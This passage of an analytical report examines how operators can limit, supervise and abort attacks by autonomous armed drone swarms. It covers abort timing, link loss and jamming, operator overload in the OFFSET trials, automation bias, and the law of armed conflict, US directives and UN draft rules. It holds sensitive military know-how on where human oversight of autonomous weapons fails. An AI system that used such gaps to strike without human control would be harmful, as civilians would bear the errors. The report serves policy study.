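Engineers can also choose the wrong limit. The safety board in Guarded Swarms had a default setting that stopped a vehicle 1.5 metres from an obstacle. The simulated drones flew at 5 metres per second and needed about 4 metres to stop, so they would have hit the obstacle even though the board worked as specified. Borghoff and colleagues raised the distance to 10 metres for the drones. They could calculate the right value from the drone's speed and braking distance, but an operator can't calculate how far from a village an attack is acceptable in the same way.

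### Limits on movement and limits on targets

Engineers can write a limit on target type in the same form as a geofence. If $s$ is the recognition score, they can set

$$h = s - 0.90$$

and have the checker block any dive for which $h$ is negative. The checker will enforce this perfectly, but a tractor with a score of 0.93 will pass.

A drone's position is easier to check than a vehicle's military use because movement follows physical laws. A drone flying at 30 metres per second cannot be a kilometre away one second later, so the checker can reject a reading that puts it there. Engineers can also measure how quickly navigation errors grow, then widen the margin to match. No comparable law connects a vehicle's appearance with its military use, and raising the minimum confidence score does not help if the classifier gives a wrong identification a high score.

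| Limit | What a checker can enforce | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Flight area | Estimated position stays inside the boundary | Whether the position is correct |
| Time window | No dive begins after 06:15 on its clock | Whether the clock is correct |
| Number of attacks | Each munition needs a permission issued before launch | Whether an attack is worth one of the permissions |
| Target type | No dive at a score below 0.90 | Whether the object is a rocket launcher |
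| People nearby | No dive if the software detects a person | Whether it has overlooked someone |

Engineers could require two different sensors to agree. In the earlier example, the classifier mistook 2% of other vehicles for launchers, and only 32% of its detections were right. If a second classifier were equally accurate and made independent errors, the two would jointly mistake only 0.04% of other vehicles for launchers. About 96% of joint detections would then be right, although the drones would miss roughly one launcher in ten.

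That would be a large improvement, but the two sensors' errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A decoy with an imitation heat signature can fool both an ordinary and a thermal camera, and the fake data in the Guarded Swarms test passed every sensor check. Two sensors are still better than one, especially against accidental errors, but engineers cannot calculate how much better until they have tested both on the same difficult objects, including decoys and civilian vehicles that look military.

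## Can a person still stop an attack after launch?

When software mistakes a tractor for a rocket launcher, an operator may still notice and cancel the attack, which the law of armed conflict can require. This takes six steps:

1. **Notice:** the operator sees that something may be wrong.
2. **Understand:** the operator works out what is happening and which drone is involved.
3. **Decide:** the operator chooses to cancel the attack.
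4. **Send:** the operator finds the right control and gives the order.
5. **Receive:** the order reaches the drone.
6. **Obey:** the drone turns away or disarms its warhead.

If any step fails, or if all six together take longer than the drone needs to reach its target, the attack goes ahead.

### How much time the operator has

Auterion's drones steered themselves over the last 200 metres. At an assumed speed of 20 metres per second, that distance takes 10 seconds. The times below are also assumptions, for an alert operator with a working radio:

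| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Notice | 2 s |
| Understand | 3 s |
| Decide | 1 s |
| Send | 1 s |
| Receive | 1 s |
| Obey | 4.5 s |
| **Total** | **12.5 s** |

The drone would hit the target 2.5 seconds before it could turn far enough to miss. For the operator to divert it in time, the problem would have to be visible when the drone was still 250 metres away.

The valley mission allows more time, because each munition transmits a picture 20 seconds before its final dive. Suppose three munitions send their pictures at the same moment. The operator needs seven seconds for each, from noticing the picture to sending a cancellation, which takes another second to arrive. The cancellations therefore arrive after 8, 15 and 22 seconds. The last arrives two seconds into the dive, so it works only if the munition still accepts orders and has room to turn.

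Asking an operator to approve every attack does not solve the problem if the requests come too fast. With 25 requests in one minute, the operator has 2.4 seconds for each, less than the time listed in the table for understanding a single picture. An operator who takes seven seconds for each gets through only eight in that minute. The other 17 have to wait if every attack needs approval, but they can go ahead unreviewed if attacks proceed unless someone objects.

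### When a munition can no longer turn away

The 4.5 seconds for obeying come from the space a drone needs to change course. If it accelerates sideways at a constant rate $a$, the time it needs to move its point of impact by a distance $d$ is

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{a}}$$

Suppose the warhead's fragments can injure people 50 metres away and the drone can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s². The drone needs about 4.5 seconds to move 50 metres sideways, and it flies 90 metres forward in that time. Once it is closer than 90 metres, an order to turn comes too late to keep people at the target out of reach of the fragments. A munition diving at 50 metres per second would have to start turning about 224 metres away, before its 200-metre dive began. The formula leaves out the time a drone takes to tilt or bank, so the last moment to order a turn is somewhat earlier.

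An operator can disarm the warhead even when it is too late to turn the drone away, because disarming requires only a message and a fuze that accepts it in flight. The drone may still hit someone at full speed, but the warhead won't explode.

A munition that turns away also needs somewhere to go. In the valley, a left turn might take it over the village. The operator has no time to look for an empty field during the dive, so someone has to choose an escape route beforehand. If several munitions break off together, they need separate routes or altitudes to avoid colliding.

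### What a drone does when it loses contact

Designers or operators have to decide in advance what a drone will do if the radio goes silent. There are four basic options:

| Response | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The drone makes no further attacks | An enemy can send the whole swarm home by jamming it |
| Wait in a holding pattern | Contact may come back | The drone uses up its battery and is easier to shoot down |
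| Continue searching, without attacking | The mission loses less time | Nobody can correct the search |
| Attack | Jamming does not protect the target | Nobody can cancel the attack |

The best response to a lost link depends on what the drone was doing. If it has not found a target, little is lost by returning. If an operator approved its attack five seconds before the link failed, completing the attack still carries out a person's decision, but that person can no longer stop it if a bus arrives. If the drone finds a new target after losing contact, no person has approved that attack. Operators therefore need a separate link-loss rule for each phase.

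Contact can also fail in only one direction. A jammer near the target drowns out the signals that the drone receives, but it may be too far from the operator's antenna to drown out the video the drone sends back. The operator can then watch the dive without being able to stop it.

Hills can have the same effect as jamming. Suppose a ridge 50 metres high stands halfway between the operator's antenna, at ground level, and a target on flat land. A drone over the target is in the antenna's line of sight only while it is above 100 metres. If it starts a ten-second dive at 150 metres and descends steadily, it loses contact almost seven seconds before impact. Another drone flying high above could relay the orders, but the swarm would then depend on that drone.

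Jamming gives armed forces a strong reason to let drones act alone. If drones return whenever they lose contact, a cheap transmitter can defeat an expensive swarm, so commanders prefer drones that carry on. The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia had no radio link to jam, so nobody could call them back either. Verbruggen points out a similar trade-off in how swarms coordinate. Decentralised swarms cope best with disrupted communications but are less predictable than centralised ones, which gives a person more reason to intervene.

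One compromise lets drones keep flying and searching under jamming, while a hard limit blocks new attacks. This protects people from attacks that nobody can cancel. It also prevents the drones from starting an attack on enemy launchers for as long as the jammer works, which some commanders will not accept.

### How an abort order spreads through a swarm

An operator may not have a direct link to every drone. The drones can pass an abort order on to one another, but each hop takes time and can fail.

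Suppose a drone that has the order transmits it every half-second, and each transmission has an independent 60% chance of arriving. That is roughly the share of messages that got through in the outdoor test by Phillips and colleagues. If two seconds remain, there is time for four transmissions:

| Hops between operator and munition | Chance that the order arrives in time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 2 | 82% |
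| 3 | 48% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 0% |

The table assumes that the drones form a single line. If the order can travel by several routes, it is more likely to arrive. But even if all eight munitions in the valley were only one hop away, there would be a 19% chance that at least one did not receive it.

A drone can also receive an order and apply it wrongly. If the operator cancels "target 4" and the drones have numbered their targets differently, they may spare the wrong vehicle. In the auctions described earlier, an order that only removes drone A from its task opens the task again, and drone B may win it. The order therefore has to cancel the task itself. It also needs a time stamp, so that a drone that was out of contact does not restart the attack by sharing its old list.

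Operators need confirmation that the order to stop arrived. If none comes, they cannot tell whether the drone never received the order or carried it out but its reply was lost.

#### Stopping an attack by staying silent

Another design does not depend on an abort order reaching the munition. The operator's station sends a permission signal once a second during the dive, and the munition breaks off if it misses three in a row. The operator can therefore end the attack by no longer sending the signal, but jamming also ends it.

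Requiring repeated permission during the dive is safer for people near the target, but it makes the weapon less reliable. If 40% of messages get lost at random, about 31% of the ten-second dives that the operator wants to complete will fail because the drone misses three permissions in a row. When the operator deliberately stops sending permission, the drone also takes up to three seconds to cancel the attack. Making the drone wait for a longer gap would reduce accidental failures but slow intentional cancellations.

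### How many drones can one person manage?

Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can manage. A common estimate is

$$N = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

Neglect time is how long a drone can work well without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it, including the time to understand its situation. If a drone can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to six others in those 60 seconds, and so manage seven drones in total.

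In an early study by Olsen and Wood, users gave goals to simulated robots that were searching an area. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that the benefit of adding robots in that study levelled off at about eight, but that some tasks show no such plateau. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone inspection, uses the formula without the added 1. In its pilot tests, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, for 25 seconds on average, which gives 10.6 drones per person. Taking manual control after a collision warning or a loss of GPS took longer, about 38 seconds. That is reasonable for an inspection, but almost four times as long as the dive in the example above.

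#### Why the estimate breaks down for swarms

The formula treats each drone as a separate job. One order can direct fifty drones in a swarm, so the operator's work does not have to grow with their number. The formula can therefore greatly underestimate how many drones a person can command.

It can also overestimate how many drones a person can supervise safely, because it uses averages and attacks have deadlines. If seven drones each need attention for 10 seconds out of every 70, at random times, then whenever one needs attention there is a 60% chance that at least one other does too. During an inspection, the second drone can hover until the operator is free, but a munition ten seconds from impact may hit before then.

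Requests from a swarm tend to come in bursts. If the sun comes out and a classifier starts mistaking shiny roofs for launchers, several drones will probably make the error at once. When a drone crashes, the others change tasks together. The operator may have nothing to do for ten minutes and then have to make five decisions in ten seconds.

Finally, the operator has to understand how the drones affect one another. Twelve drones form 66 pairs, and each drone can move in response to any of the other eleven. Verbruggen notes that operators often judge a swarm by its visible shape and movement, which do not always show how well it is doing.

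In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) say the limit depends on the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour. They tested a small part of the "notice" step. Across two studies, 34 people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone disappeared during each clip, and participants had to name its colour.

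Adding or removing two drones from one clip to the next made little difference to accuracy. Compared with no change, participants did worse when the number rose by eight and better when it fell by eight. They also rated their workload as equal or higher after small reductions, as if some of the earlier effort lingered. Swarm sizes can jump like this in a real mission, for example when two groups regain contact after passing a ridge. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could report a missing drone automatically, so their results are more relevant to unexpected problems that no alarm covers.

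### One commander and a hundred robots

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the OFFSET programme (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), which produced the best field data on how hard it is to command a large swarm. Teams sent unarmed drones and ground robots through mock towns on army training sites. Coded tags represented people, bombs and other objects, and the robots simulated attacks by radio.

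Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. They studied two commanders at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Each wore a virtual reality headset, started prepared mission plans and gave orders such as "survey this building". Software could then choose the vehicles and their routes. Another program estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise.

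Over 12 shifts, the program classed 377 of 12,181 estimates, or about 3%, as overload. The swarms varied in size:

- Four of the shifts took place in a hotel conference room because of rain and used only virtual vehicles, at most 93 of them.
- On a day with important visitors, one commander had 91 real vehicles and later 30 virtual ones, and deployed 103 different vehicles during the shift, though not all at once.
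- The largest swarm had 140 real and 50 virtual vehicles, but both commanders shared it, and the researchers recorded the workload of only one.

#### When the overload occurred

The average of 3% is a poor guide to whether a commander could stop an attack, because overload came in concentrated spells. In the first 35 minutes of the visitors' day, while the team tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible, the program classed 16% of its estimates as overload. One spell later that day lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander tried to find out which vehicles were still active and which needed new batteries. The longest came during repeated communication failures and lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, long enough for 25 consecutive ten-second dives. Commanders were most likely to be overloaded when something had gone wrong, which is also when they are most likely to need to intervene.

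In an incident on 17 November, the chain broke at the "send" step. The team started a mission in strong wind at 13:31, and some older drones began to fall almost immediately. Colleagues asked the commander to recall the others of that type, but the commander's display was not receiving data from the vehicles, and the commander could not send orders until the connection was restored. The commander began to call the drones back at 13:37, six minutes after the mission started.

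During other failures, the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date. The commanders kept assigning tasks, and one later said, "We were flying blind." A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 600 metres in half a minute, so an operator using such a display could try to cancel an attack that had already happened.

Both commanders said that selecting individual vehicles added to their workload. One felt "red lined" when unable to trust the software to choose them. In one shift, that commander had to pick simulated drones out of a mixed group, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. Stopping one attack without stopping the mission poses a similar difficulty, because a person must find one drone among many.

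#### How far the results apply to armed swarms

Two people are a very small sample, and both had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload with a model instead of measuring it, although one commander considered visual workload the largest part of the job. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety problems and relayed messages.

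According to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), the commander of another OFFSET team set the goals and the plan, while a separate operator directly commanded the swarm. The team also included a "swarm health engineer" and people who worked in the field.

The tags also made recognition far easier than it would be in combat. Adams and colleagues expect that more false detections or live video could increase the commander's workload. They had tried video in earlier exercises, but poor image quality and limited bandwidth made it of little use outdoors. An operator would need good pictures to check whether a vehicle is a launcher or a tractor.

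The study is good evidence that a trained person can direct a large swarm towards a goal, but it did not test whether that person could notice a wrong target in time to stop the attack.

Results from ground robots may not carry over to drones. Adams told IEEE Spectrum that earlier research, which found that more robots meant more work and often worse performance, had focused on ground vehicles. These must get past kerbs and other barriers that drones can fly over.

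### Why people approve a machine's mistakes

Even an operator with enough time may accept a wrong suggestion. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice and overlook evidence against it. In a laboratory experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to alert them to events, these participants missed more of them than people without the aid did. Some also followed its advice when other instruments showed that it was wrong. The participants were students in a simulated flight task, so the experiment does not establish how strong the effect is among trained soldiers.

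A more accurate classifier can make the problem worse. If 95% of its detections are right, the operator sees 19 correct suggestions for every wrong one. After approving many launchers in a row, the operator may approve a tractor too. If only 32% are right, as in the earlier example, the operator learns to check each one but soon has too many to check. Verbruggen warns that operators may trust the system too much or too little, particularly in the heat of battle.

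The display also affects which mistakes an operator can catch. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report mainly about disaster response, points out that software has already filtered, scored and ranked what operators see. If the screen shows a close-up of a truck labeled "launcher, 0.93", the operator can question the label but cannot see the family standing beside the truck. A wider picture would help, as would asking the operator to identify the vehicle before showing the software's answer, but both take time.

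Supervising a reliable system also becomes boring. Verbruggen notes that supervision tires people less than direct control but lets their attention drift more easily, and that someone who suddenly has to take over needs time to understand the situation. Some weapons are designed to require an action that nobody performs by habit. The Aegis naval system, for example, can't fire a missile until someone inserts a physical key. This ensures that a person takes part in the decision, though that person may still not look at the target.

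Operators can resist automation bias. The commanders in the Swarm Forge trial rejected the civilian pickups. But the pickups were outside the operating area, which probably made them easier to recognize as errors than a tractor in the middle of a convoy.

### When intervening makes a swarm perform worse

An operator who corrects a swarm as soon as it behaves strangely can make matters worse, because the drones may still be carrying out the previous order. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) explains that a swarm needs time to stabilise after an instruction before it is ready for the next one. Researchers call the benefit of leaving it alone during this time "neglect benevolence".

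Suppose the valley's drones need five seconds to complete an auction, and every new order makes them start again. An operator who sends a correction every four seconds will keep them from ever agreeing, and they will keep turning from one task to another. In Verbruggen's example, a swarm has partly broken up, and repeated orders to join together can break it up further, so waiting would have been better.

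Waiting is difficult because the operator cannot easily tell a swarm that is still settling from one that has misinterpreted the order. The 2018 survey suggests estimating whether the swarm is ready from the time since the last intervention, how closely the drones stay together and how accurately they hold their direction. A display that used these measures to show "still carrying out your last order" would be more useful than expecting operators to learn to judge readiness themselves under fire.

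Neglect benevolence is a reason to be patient with orders that the drones have to coordinate, such as changing formation or dividing up a new area, but not to delay an abort order. If a munition is diving at a tractor, the operator has to act immediately, even if the rest of the swarm becomes disorganised. Designers can reduce this conflict by letting each munition obey an abort order on its own, without an auction or a vote. Verbruggen reports that some researchers think it is hard to abort a mission once a swarm behaves dangerously. A separate stop function on each drone would avoid part of that difficulty, but only for drones that receive the order.

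### What approval, veto and supervision can prevent

A person can approve each attack (in the loop), veto attacks (on the loop), or supervise the mission as a whole by changing its limits or suspending it without examining each target.

| | Approval of each attack | Veto | Mission-level supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator can prevent | A wrong attack before it begins | A wrong attack, if the operator notices it in time and the order arrives | Further attacks after a mistake, or attacks in an area the operator has closed |
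| What the operator is likely to miss | A change after approval, such as an arriving bus | Anything that happens while attention is elsewhere | The first wrong attack |
| If the operator does nothing | No attack | The attack proceeds | Attacks continue within the limits |
| If the radio link fails before a decision | No attack, unless the operator has approved it in advance | The attack proceeds, unless a link-loss rule blocks it | Attacks continue, unless a link-loss rule blocks them |

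Requiring an operator's approval before an attack offers the strongest protection, because the attack doesn't happen if the operator delays or doesn't respond. This works only if the operator has enough time and information to refuse. The operator also needs to be able to veto the attack after approving it, because a person can enter the area before impact.

An operator can veto an attack only if all six steps work before the deadline. In the valley, the link-loss rule lets a munition attack even if it has just lost contact, so the operator then has no way to stop it. A better rule would block the dive unless the munition receives confirmation that the operator's station has its picture. The operator could still overlook the picture, but the munition would no longer attack when a broken radio had kept the picture from arriving.

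Mission-level supervision suits large swarms because the operator does not have to answer a separate request for each attack. An operator who sees one drone hit a farm vehicle might suspend all attacks in time to spare a second and third vehicle. If the swarm attacks all three within five seconds, however, the operator learns of the mistake too late to prevent any of the attacks. The limits set before launch then have to prevent the mistakes that an operator approving each attack might have caught.

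The three forms can also apply to different tasks in the same mission. An operator can let the software choose routes, supervise how it divides the search areas and still approve every attack.

### Would swarms do better without intervention?

Timothy Chung, who managed the OFFSET programme, argued that human control can hinder a swarm that faces attacks on several fronts, because people cannot react quickly enough. He argued that the systems can do better if nobody intervenes. General John Murray, then head of US Army Futures Command, asked whether a person could pick out the targets for a swarm and make 100 separate decisions, and whether a human in the loop was even necessary.

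The evidence supports Chung's view of coordination. People are too slow to steer drones around one another, and research on neglect benevolence shows that well-meant corrections can make a swarm perform worse. A person defending a base against incoming drones may also lose it in the time it takes to check images.

Critics reply that approval under such pressure is only nominal. Verbruggen warns that operators who make the final decision to strike may still not be meaningfully engaged or may fail to question the machine's recommendation. Longo makes a similar point about procedures in which operators confirm prompts. Operators may keep formal responsibility for a decision but lose the practical means to interrupt it. With 2.4 seconds for each request, they could probably do little more than trust the software.

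Chung and the critics agree that people react too slowly for some decisions. Chung's argument supports removing the person from those decisions, while the critics' argument supports slowing the machine down or not using it for them.

Which conclusion is right depends partly on what "better" means. A swarm that completes more tasks without intervention may also attack more wrong targets, and a test that counts only completed tasks will not measure this. The robots in OFFSET's exercises identified objects by their tags, so the exercises could not show how often a person would have prevented a mistake. Chung said the programme was based on the assumption that AI would become reliable enough at identifying enemies. If a classifier's detections are right only 32% of the time, removing the operator would remove the only check on the 68% that are wrong.

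Operators can also limit how often a swarm requests decisions. If checking an attack takes seven seconds, a hard limit of one request every ten seconds leaves the operator three seconds to spare. The software would hold back further requests, and a munition whose request has not been answered would keep circling. The valley's three permitted attacks would take at least 20 seconds from the first request to the last, a small delay for a 45-minute mission. With 25 targets, the last request would come four minutes after the first, and some launchers could drive away in the meantime. A commander who cannot accept that delay needs tighter limits on area and target type, because the operator will not have time to check each attack.

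## What do law and military policy require of operators' limits?

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, imposes duties on the people who plan, order and carry out attacks, though no treaty has rules written for drone swarms. An operator who will not see the target must meet most of these duties through the limits set before launch. The Pentagon has its own rule on time and area for autonomous weapons, and states have spent three years in Geneva working on a text that would add limits on target types and the number of attacks.

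### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The main treaty on the conduct of attacks is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined it. Many of its rules still bind them as customary law, which develops from the consistent practice of states, but they do not always accept the protocol's exact wording.

**Distinction** means attackers may aim only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. Those circumstances can change while a weapon is searching. A farmer's lorry that is a military objective at 05:30 because it is carrying ammunition may no longer be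 one at 06:10.

**Proportionality** prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The treaty gives no ratio for comparing them. Attacking the same launcher can be lawful in an empty field but unlawful beside a crowded clinic. A limit on target type addresses only the military advantage, so limits on place and time have to address the expected harm to civilians.

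Attackers must take **precautions** to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target and choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. An army that has both a munition it can recall and one it cannot may therefore have to use the recallable one near a village.

Attackers must also choose the target that poses the least danger to civilians when several offer a similar advantage. Suppose the valley's swarm has one attack left and finds two launchers of equal value, one in open country and one 60 metres from a farmhouse. Planning software that scores only value and flying distance will select the one beside the farmhouse if it is closer. To follow the rule, the software needs an estimate of the danger to civilians, or the operator has to set a minimum distance from buildings.

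### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Article 57(2)(b) of the protocol requires people to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The duty applies to the crew carrying out an attack as well as the commander who ordered it.

With a swarm, it is unclear to whom the danger has to become apparent. Suppose a munition detects a bus beside the launcher with its camera but sends the operator no picture. The law imposes obligations on people, not on machines, so a lawyer could argue that nobody knew of the bus or had to act. If that argument held, an army could avoid the duty by building weapons that do not report what they detect. The duty to take precautions closes much of this gap. If the software can detect a bus, programming it to break off the attack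 is a feasible precaution, and an army that omits it may already have broken the law at launch.

Under the Red Cross's study of customary law, an attacker must do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an attack when the duty to do so arises. A gunner who learns of civilians at the target therefore doesn't have to recall a shell already fired, since that is impossible. But a shell lands within a minute or two, while the valley's munitions may attack at any time in a 45-minute window. Much more can become apparent in that time, so the operator's choice of a weapon that cannot be recalled matters more.

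### Is the attack the launch or each strike?

Whether an operator can fulfil these duties without knowing the exact target, time and place depends partly on what counts as a single attack. The protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which leaves unclear whether a swarm that strikes three launchers has carried out one attack or three.

#### One attack, from launch to last strike

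On the launch reading, the operator makes one decision to attack, and everything the swarm does within its limits carries out that decision. How states assess military advantage gives this reading some support. When Britain joined the protocol in 1998, it declared that an attack's military advantage means the advantage of the attack as a whole, not of isolated parts of it.

The operator then has to verify and weigh everything before launch, for every strike that the limits allow. This lets the operator average the expected harm across the places a strike might hit. Suppose a launcher is equally likely to be in any of 20 places in the valley. Nobody is near 19 of them, but ten people live beside the last, and a strike there would kill them all. The expected number of deaths is 0.5 per strike, or 1.5 for three strikes. A commander might accept 1.5 expected deaths to destroy three launchers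 but would not approve killing ten people to destroy one.

If the operator knows about the ten people, the duty to take precautions requires a no-strike zone around their home, whichever reading is correct. The averaging therefore matters most for people who move or whom the operator does not know about.

Under the launch reading, the duty to cancel lasts until the final strike. If the operator learns at 05:50 that families are sheltering in the valley, they may have to stop all the remaining strikes. An operator without a radio link can't do that, so the limits set at launch have to be tight enough to allow for such news. The treaty expressly provides for suspending attacks, which is hard to reconcile with any argument that the attack, and the duty to cancel it, end once the drones have left.

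Treating a swarm's launch as a single attack is hardest to defend in towns. The protocol prohibits attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, and at launch the operator may have only a category of target in mind. It also prohibits bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town or village as one, so even if the launch counted as one attack, an operator could not treat a whole town with launchers scattered through it as one target.

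#### A separate attack for each strike

Under the strike reading, each dive is a separate attack. This reading fits the checks that the law requires, because attackers can establish whether an object is military and who is next to it only for a particular object at a particular moment.

Applied strictly, this reading would limit a swarm without a radio link to targets that a person had selected before launch, because nobody could verify any others. A milder reading requires verification only as far as is feasible. A recent look at the area, a closed road and a short time window could then count as verifying targets the operator never sees.

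Opponents reply that armed forces have long used weapons whose users do not see what they hit, such as naval mines and radar-homing missiles. Mines, however, do not clearly support the view that an attack begins at launch. According to the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the protocol, the general feeling in discussions of the treaty was that a mine amounts to an attack whenever it directly endangers a person. By that standard, the attack in the valley would begin when armed munitions permitted to strike endanger people there, after the launch but before the first dive.

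#### What the readings mean for a new plan

If the swarm switches from a launcher in a field to one beside a farmhouse, it is still carrying out the same attack on the launch reading, provided that the operator's limits cover both launchers and the operator took the possible harm into account. On the strike reading, this is a new attack that needs its own verification. Changing route or swapping search sectors makes no legal difference on either reading, unless it removes a precaution such as the camera on the village road.

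The strike reading fits the duty to cancel better, because what becomes apparent during a mission usually concerns one target. It still lets commanders count the military advantage of the whole operation. In practice, both readings give an operator who cannot intervene reason to set limits so tight that the facts known at launch will still be true at the last strike. The readings differ most when such limits are impossible, for example because the road has to stay open. A strict version of the strike reading would then rule out the mission, while the launch reading would allow it if the expected harm was not excessive.

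### The Pentagon's rule on time and area

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023, sets US policy on autonomous weapons. Its general standard is that the design of these weapons must leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It does not require a person to approve each attack.

The directive is more specific about limits, requiring testing to show that a weapon will complete engagements within a time frame, geographic area and other relevant constraints, consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

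Several details matter for a swarm:

- **Completing an attack.** The valley's settings allow a final dive to begin until 06:15, so a ten-second dive could end at 06:15:10. If the commander intended all attacks to be over by 06:15, a munition would have to break off or ask for more time.
- **Lost contact.** A munition without a radio link cannot obtain further input. Terminating the engagement is then its only permitted response once it can no longer stay within its time or area.
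- **Intentions.** A swarm could stay inside its rectangle and still do something the commander did not intend, such as withdrawing the camera from the road. Whether that breaks the rule depends on how precisely someone recorded the intention.
- **Size.** The rule sets no maximum. An area of 10,000 square kilometres and a window of six hours would satisfy it if that was what the commander intended and the weapon stayed within those bounds.

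The directive also has a rule for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. If such a weapon is on an unmanned vehicle and loses contact, it must not select new targets on its own. A drone could still take over a lost drone's target, because a person had already selected it, but could not attack something it had just detected. This rule would not cover the valley's munitions, because they select their own targets. Most weapons of that kind need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

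### What changed in US policy in 2026

In April 2026 the US military revised its targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to attack. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg reviewed it and reported on it in an article carried by NDTV. According to the doctrine, a human in the loop currently initiates actions. The doctrine also describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

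In a swarm, this would mean moving from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. The passage is in a chapter on the future of targeting, so it describes a direction and does not authorise any particular weapon. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for "priorities, effects, and timing" in their area. A Pentagon official, asked about the changes, told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official's statement describes present use, which the doctrine predicts will change.

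On 5 June President Trump ordered an updated directive on autonomous weapons to take account of AI's growing capabilities. His memorandum calls for AI systems "that respect the chain of command and operational authorities", according to the Associated Press report *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in Broadband Breakfast. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had 90 days to update the policy, which would put the deadline at 3 September. Both reports date from June, so they do not establish whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

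A weapon can be under the chain of command without having narrow limits. If the right officer approves a six-hour search of a whole province, a swarm that carries out the search is operating within the chain of command. The requirement to finish within a set time and area, or else stop or ask the operator, ties a replanning swarm to a particular decision. An updated directive could keep, loosen or drop that requirement, and this matters more for operators' limits than whether the directive keeps the phrase about human judgment.

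### The limits in the UN draft

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts that the treaty's members set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons in 2016. The group's 2023 report called for limits on target types and on the duration, geographical scope and scale of operations. The group then spent three years working on "elements" for a possible international instrument.

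The most detailed public version of these limits is in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft of 18 December. Paragraph 7 lists measures through which states should ensure human judgement and control. The valley mission would meet some of them more easily than others:

| Measure in the December draft | What it would mean in the valley |
|---|---|
| 7A: a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing legal obligations | A person has to judge the legality of the mission, including how the software selects targets |
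| 7B: limits on target types, duration, geographical scope and number of autonomous engagements | The operator has set all four |
| 7C: no significant change to mission parameters by the system without human intervention | The swarm may not move the 06:15 deadline to 06:45 on its own |
| 7D: timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | A timer that disarms the munitions could be enough, even if nobody can reach them by radio |
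| 7E: a defined perimeter and use only against military objects | The rectangle and the restriction to rocket launchers |

Paragraph 7B gives no figures. It is meant to ensure that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, so the permitted size of an area would depend on how well they can predict what will happen there. The limit on the number of engagements covers only those the weapon undertakes autonomously, so attacks that a person approves one by one would not count toward it.

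The restriction on replanning in 7C would allow the drones to exchange search sectors or reassign a target launcher from one munition to another, since neither changes what the operator set. But the word "significantly" leaves room for dispute. A programmer might consider a five-minute extension insignificant, even if someone is due to use the road at 06:20. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that observers at a January 2026 consultation on the draft raised concerns about this word. The clause also mentions real-time machine learning. If a classifier keeps learning during the mission and begins to count delivery vans as launchers, the limit has changed even though the menu still shows the same target type.

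Binding limits like these would have precedents. A 1907 treaty on naval mines banned unanchored mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them, which is in effect a link-loss rule. Under a 1996 protocol to the conventional weapons treaty, at least 90% of anti-personnel mines delivered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. Paragraph 7B contains nothing an inspector could measure in this way, and the December draft uses "should" for all the measures in the table.

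### How the wording changed in 2026

At the March session, the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Many delegations considered this too weak. The difference is large for a swarm without a radio link, because an operator can exercise judgement and care in good faith before launch and still have no control afterwards.

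The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists a further working draft of 5 June, a draft report of 7 July and a revision of 3 September. The measures on human control moved to paragraph 36 of the July draft. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to preserve the measures' level of detail. It also objected that the draft no longer restricted autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature".

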